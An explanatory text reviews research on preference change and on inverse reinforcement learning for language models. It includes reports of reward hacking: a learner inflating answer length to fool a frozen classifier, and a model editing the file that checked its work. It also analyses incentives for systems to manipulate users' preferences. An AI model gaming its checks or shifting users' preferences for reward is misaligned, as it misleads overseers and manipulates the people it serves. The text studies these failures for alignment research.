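Later preferences aren't always better or always worse than earlier ones. *Constructive Alignment* cites studies in which people gain self-control and think further ahead as they grow older, which is a reason to trust their later preferences. It also cites evidence that making a choice can change what people prefer, mostly when their preference was weak or uncertain. A machine that suggests choices to people who are unsure what they want can therefore help create the preferences it then measures.

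### When the machine causes the change

Carroll and colleagues model this by letting the machine's actions affect the person as well as the environment. The person has a cognitive state $\theta$, which fixes how they evaluate each step, and the machine's action affects both the next state and the next $\theta$:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first one has a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that has a reward of 100. The current Bob wants the system never to show him any, while the conspiracy theorist he could become would want it to always show them, so no policy is best for both.

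Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned machine should do in such cases:

| Definition | What the machine should pursue | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step as the person judges it at that moment | Shows Bob conspiracies, because the converted Bob enjoys them |
| Final reward | Every step as the person judges it at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so manipulation can pay even in one step |
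| Initial reward | Every step as the person judged it at the start | Locks in old preferences, and may still change the person |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step as the person would have judged it without the machine | Cannot help people improve beyond their natural course, and may still change them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, but without altering how preferences develop | Often permits nothing except inaction |
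| Myopic reward | Only the current step | Favours clickbait, and makes the machine less capable |
| Privileged reward | Every step as judged by one reward that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | A policy that no possible version of the person considers worse than inaction, with no further improvement available for one version except at another's expense | Often leaves only inaction |

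Real-time reward seems a natural objective, and Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to maximising it. They prove that, with a long enough planning horizon, it is optimal to cause a lasting change in the person if that change allows a higher average reward than any policy that leaves the person alone. The proof covers deterministic cases with one possible, irreversible change.

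Suppose a car could make the commuter mind lateness less, reducing the penalty from 40 minutes to 10. The motorway would then cost 28 minutes instead of 34, and the best road would cost 2 minutes less each morning than the river road does now. Even if changing the commuter's mind cost the equivalent of 100 minutes, the car would recover that in 50 mornings. A shorter horizon removes the incentive to change the commuter's preferences but creates others. For example, it favours clickbait headlines, because the click comes at once and the loss of trust comes later.

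A machine that judges everything by a person's initial reward can still have a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he never acts on it. A machine that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet and keep him at it even after he finds that he hates it.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. Its main condition is that the machine's policy $\pi$ must score at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have:

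$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

This permits influence that every version of the person would welcome. But it gives a veto even to versions that would exist only if the machine created them, and in Bob's case it permits only inaction. It also requires knowing what "doing nothing" means, which is unclear for a system that people already use every day.

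The examples are small, and Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine knows all the possible rewards and how they change. This assumption makes the negative result stronger, because the same choice would remain even if an estimator tracked preferences perfectly. The rewards alone also don't determine which influence is acceptable. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which a child hates at first and later loves, the rewards stay the same, but many parents would approve of the influence.

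A car can at least keep its old estimate of the lateness penalty beside the new one, and ask the commuter about it when the two diverge. But the commuter will answer according to their current preferences, and if the car caused the change, they may be happy with it. Asking in advance which changes they would welcome avoids that problem, but only until the commuter takes the instruction back, as Alice did.

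## What do demonstrations reveal when language models are trained on them?

Developers convey human intentions to language models in several ways, and the standard ones do not include inferring an explicit reward from demonstrations. Such inference is therefore not the basic way human intentions reach an AI, even though people often can't write down what they want from a machine.

### How language models get their aims

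*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes three of the routes. All of them start from a model that has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of documents. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning, a form of plain imitation, in which they collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by a stronger model, and train the model to make those answers more probable.

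In the second route, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward function to these choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the model to score higher on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward function and trains the model directly to make the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones.

For mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can replace human judgement. One published reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, subtracts 2 for a missing or unreadable one, and adds or subtracts 1 depending on the format. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on rewards of this kind. The model reasoned well but mixed languages in its answers, so DeepSeek added later stages of imitation and comparisons for the final R1 model.

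A fourth route is to write the aims down. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. The document mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but it sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

| Route | What people supply | Does anyone infer a reward from demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Example answers | Not explicitly, though the trained model implies one |
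| Comparisons | Choices between two answers | No, the reward comes from the choices |
| Automatic checkers | Tests or correct answers | No, an engineer writes the reward |
| Written principles | A description of good behaviour | No, the aims are already in words |

A person who picks between two answers is arguably demonstrating a choice. Zeng and colleagues show that fitting a reward to such comparisons is a special case of IRL in which the expert has only two actions. IRL in this broad sense is widespread, but it recovers what people approve of when they read an answer, which may differ from what they would write.

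Comparisons pooled from several people may not fit any single reward function. Suppose three people rank three answers as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce all three majority preferences.

Demonstrations still matter to every training method, because a model can follow a written principle only after learning from human text what the words mean. The model learns this by imitation, which doesn't require recovering a reward function.

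### Writing as a series of decisions

To apply IRL to text, researchers treat writing as a sequence of choices. The state is the prompt plus every token so far, the action is the next token, and the environment adds that token to the state. The language model is the policy, and a complete answer is a trajectory. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so it has 128,000 possible actions at each step.

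This environment is simpler than the commuter's in that it involves no chance and the observer knows it exactly, so the observer can't mistake bad luck, such as a traffic jam, for a bad choice. However, the states contain only text. If a patient follows a doctor's written advice and recovers, the recovery is not part of any state. A reward learned from the doctor's answers can therefore capture the way good advice is written, but the answers provide no direct information about whether the advice works.

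### The reward implied by imitation

Fine-tuning a model on demonstrations already yields a reward. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of an IRL method called inverse soft Q-learning, provided that there is no discounting and no extra penalty on the reward. Before a language model chooses a token, it computes a score for every candidate, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Li and colleagues treat the scores as soft Q-values. With an entropy weight of 1, this gives

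$$\log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s'$ is the text after adding token $a$. The log-probability of a token is therefore a reward plus potential shaping. This is the log-policy reward again, so it restates the model's habits without explaining them.

It can still be useful for training, because it gives a separate score to every token. Used directly, it would favour short answers, since log-probabilities are never positive. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens scores −1.05 and one of 100 tokens scores −10.5. Li and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

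$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{final}}(a|s) - \log \pi_{\text{half}}(a|s)$$

In one example, Li and colleagues took a correct solution to a problem about a worker who earns 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, and changed 1.2 to 2.2. The reward was low at the wrong digit. Models trained further on this reward also did better on instruction-following tests than models that were only fine-tuned. But the reward measures what the model learned in the second half of fine-tuning, so a habit the model had fully acquired by the halfway point gets no reward, however much the expert cares about it.

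### Learning the reward and the policy together

A more explicit approach trains a reward and a language model against each other. For a prompt $x$, let $y$ be the expert's answer and $y'$ the model's own. The version that Zeng and colleagues give amounts to

$$\max_{r}\,\min_{\pi}\; E\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big] + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The maximisation step finds a reward that puts the expert's answers as far as possible above the model's, and the minimisation step changes the model to close that gap. In practice, the two steps alternate. The last term is a penalty, with strength $\lambda$, that grows as the policy $\pi$ moves away from the starting model $\pi_0$. Zeng and colleagues replace the plain difference in rewards with a function that levels off, because otherwise the reward could grow without limit.

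For any given reward, the best policy is

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Under this formula, the recovered reward depends on the starting model as well as the expert. Suppose an expert gives polite answers 90 per cent of the time and curt ones otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 1. If the starting model is polite 20 per cent of the time, the reward for politeness that reproduces the expert's behaviour is 3.58. If the starting model is polite 60 per cent of the time, the reward is 1.79, and at 90 per cent it is zero. The reward describes how the model has to change to match the expert, so it is weak evidence of how much the expert values politeness.

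Zeng and colleagues argue that IRL should generalise better than imitation because it recovers the expert's goal. They cite a result that an imitator's errors can grow with the square of the task's length, but also a newer analysis in which imitation does not get worse on long tasks if training minimises its loss exactly. Since an unrestricted reward can reproduce imitation, any advantage of IRL has to come from restricting the reward or from training the model on its own answers.

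### PARED: a reward with eight features

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) restrict the reward enough that a person can read it. Their method, PARED, reduces each answer to eight numbers. Two are scores from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness, which the language model Gemma 3 27B assigns. Five describe the answer's mix of topics, based on its words, and the last is its length.

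A simple classifier then learns to separate the expert's answers from the learner's own. It uses the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, which makes 44 weights and a constant. If $D$ is the probability it gives that an answer came from the expert, the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log D(\phi(x,y))$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ stands for the eight numbers. This is a small version of adversarial IRL. As the learner improves, PARED keeps refitting the classifier to its recent answers.

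Wiliński and colleagues' main experiment used 4,000 demonstrations, which answered each of 2,000 prompts once for an adult and once for a child. Half the prompts were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Each audience had its own classifier, but both shared one learner, the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the trained learner's answers against the starting model's on 400 new prompts per audience. The researchers presented each pair of answers in both orders and excluded pairs where the verdict changed with the order.

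| Training method | Win rate, from the starting model | Win rate, after imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 79.0% | |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

For DPO, Wiliński and colleagues treated the expert's answer as chosen and a saved answer from the learner as rejected, so nobody had to compare answers.

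Applying PARED after imitation added almost 7 percentage points without any new demonstrations, which is good evidence that the model had not learned everything useful from them through imitation. Imitation alone still did better than PARED applied directly to the starting model. With only 500 demonstrations, however, imitation reached 57.9 per cent, while PARED reached 64.6 per cent from the starting model and 65.5 per cent after imitation.

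PARED's lead over DPO is less certain, because the 95 per cent intervals overlap (83.0 to 88.2 for PARED, 78.9 to 84.7 for DPO) and don't include variation between training runs.

To check whether learning the weights from demonstrations was worthwhile, the third row of the table gives results for maximising a simple average of the two scores, which ignores the demonstrations. From the starting model, this worked just as well as PARED. After imitation, it made the learner worse, while PARED made it better. But when Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 4B as the learner, the simple average won 75.9 per cent after imitation and PARED only 61.8 per cent.

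### How the learner exploited length

Wiliński and colleagues also trained the learner against a classifier that was fitted once and then frozen. The classifier had positive weights on length and length squared for both audiences. The demonstrations averaged 532 tokens. The learner's answers averaged 574 tokens after imitation and 1,480 by the end of training against the frozen classifier.

The weights explain why. They apply to the length divided by 2,048, and for adults they are 2.57 on length and 2.75 on its square. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.4 to the log-odds from these two terms alone, which multiplies the odds of "expert" by about ten. (Length also interacts with the other features, so this isn't its full effect.)

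Without regular refitting, the classifier ended up scoring the learner's answers above the expert's. A randomly chosen expert answer outscored a randomly chosen learner answer only 7.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The learner's win rate against the starting model, as scored by the judge, was only 58.1 per cent, well below that of imitation alone. With regular refitting, the win rate was 85.8 per cent and the average length stayed near 650 tokens.

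Because the reward was readable, anyone who looked at its weights could have seen the risk before training. But the reward was reliable only for answers like those it was fitted on, much as the almond-pouring robot's learned cost was reliable only near the demonstrated movements.

This is a difficulty for *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026), which proposes that developers learn a reward separately from any particular model, so that people can inspect, correct and reuse it. Such a reward has to stay reliable for whatever behavior a model learns in training. Malomgré and Simoens expect flaws and suggest a cycle of automated attacks and human repairs, but so far they have illustrated the idea only with a toy example.

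Another solution is to remove length from the features. Without length, PARED reached 84.6 per cent both from the starting model and after imitation. These results come from a separate round of judging, so the comparison is rough, but removing length seems to have had about as much effect as adding imitation.

### What PARED recovered

Despite the paper's title, the expert that wrote the demonstrations was GPT-5.1, not a human. It followed written instructions to give helpful answers with standard precautions for adults, and stricter, age-appropriate ones for children. The intention was therefore already in writing before GPT-5.1 produced the answers that PARED turned into a reward.

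Much of that reward may describe GPT-5.1's style rather than the instructions. In a preliminary test, the classifier scored the answer from GPT-5.1, the expert, above one from a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, 87.5 per cent of the time. When both answers came from GPT-5.1, one with the special instructions and one without, this fell to 67.6 per cent. The instructions had a detectable effect, but the classifier was much better at telling the two models apart.

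The reward also covers only the features that the researchers chose. None of the eight measures honesty, so an expert who never lies and one who often does could get the same reward, unless lying changed their scores on those eight. Even the meaning of "helpful" came from the model that assigned the scores, and the demonstrations supplied only the weights.

Those weights depend on the learner as well as the expert. Wiliński and colleagues show that if the learner matches the expert's averages for all the features, their squares and their products, the best classifier has weights of zero. A harmless expert and an equally harmless learner would therefore produce a reward with no weight on harmlessness, even if the expert cares about it.

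PARED is supposed to bring the learner closer to the expert, and it did when applied to the starting model. In the best result, where it was applied after imitation, a measure of the distance between their features rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 even as the win rate improved. The higher win rate therefore didn't come from a closer overall match to the expert on these features. Wiliński and colleagues accept that a judge model may partly reward style or length. The experiment shows that a reward learned from demonstrations can improve a model's scores, but not that it captures what the expert wanted.

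### Rewards with and without a checker

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) use a much more flexible reward in *Escaping the Verifier*. In their method, RARO, a language model writes an answer, then acts as a critic that compares it with the expert's answer and either guesses which one is the expert's or declares a tie. The writer earns full reward when the critic guesses wrong and partial reward for a tie.

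Using demonstrations alone, RARO improved substantially on imitation. On a puzzle that involves making 24 from four integers, it solved 54.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for imitation and 57.7 per cent for training with a checker. On harder mathematics, with a larger model, RARO scored 57.5 per cent, imitation 42.3 per cent and training with a checker 66.2 per cent. GPT-5 judged RARO's poems better than the expert's 25 per cent of the time, against 5.9 per cent for imitation. However, the reward is a language model's verdict, with no list of weights to inspect, and Cai and colleagues leave making it interpretable to future work.

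When a checker can score answers as correct (1) or incorrect (0), demonstrations can supply what the checker leaves out. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) introduce VARL, a method that multiplies this score by a classifier's estimate of how likely the answer is to have come from the expert. One test used programmers' corrections to faulty code as demonstrations. VARL raised the share of successful repairs from 50 to 65 per cent and kept the changes small, as the programmers had. Training on the checker alone led the model to rewrite whole programs, and training on the classifier alone kept the changes small but did not improve accuracy. Damani and colleagues suggest that style is easier to learn from demonstrations than correctness because style is directly visible, while correctness is only implicit.

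In another test, the model could cheat by editing the file that checked its work. It cheated more than 96 per cent of the time when imitation was followed by training with the checker, but 1 per cent of the time with VARL, even though a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating. Once the learner cheated more often than the expert, the classifier probably learned to treat cheating as a sign that an output came from the learner. If most of the demonstrations had contained cheating, this would not have prevented it.

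### Working backwards from a trained model

IRL can also treat a trained language model as the expert, to find out what its training rewarded. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tested this with a known reward. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, then applied a margin method to the outputs. The recovered rewards separated toxic from harmless sentences with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy. Training the smaller model afresh on its recovered reward cut the probability of toxic output from 12.4 to 6.2 per cent, about the same as the original reward had achieved.

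The test was easier than a real audit because Joselowitz and colleagues paired harmless outputs from the trained model with toxic ones from before training, which built the relevant difference into the data. An auditor checking for an unknown aim wouldn't know which outputs to pair.

Eight of the recovered rewards classified sentences about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because a developer can choose among several plausible interpretations. It is a problem for an auditor, though, because the sizes of the rewards matter when training combines them with another aim, such as being useful.

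Later work tries to address these weaknesses. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian IRL to show an auditor how uncertain the recovered reward is. *Learning from Failures* (2025) focuses on pairs of answers that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or can barely separate. *IR³* (2026) searches the recovered reward for features that encourage a model to exploit flaws in its training. All these methods need outputs that are influenced by the relevant aim. If a model behaves badly only in situations that the auditor never tries, its recorded answers will fit a harmless reward.
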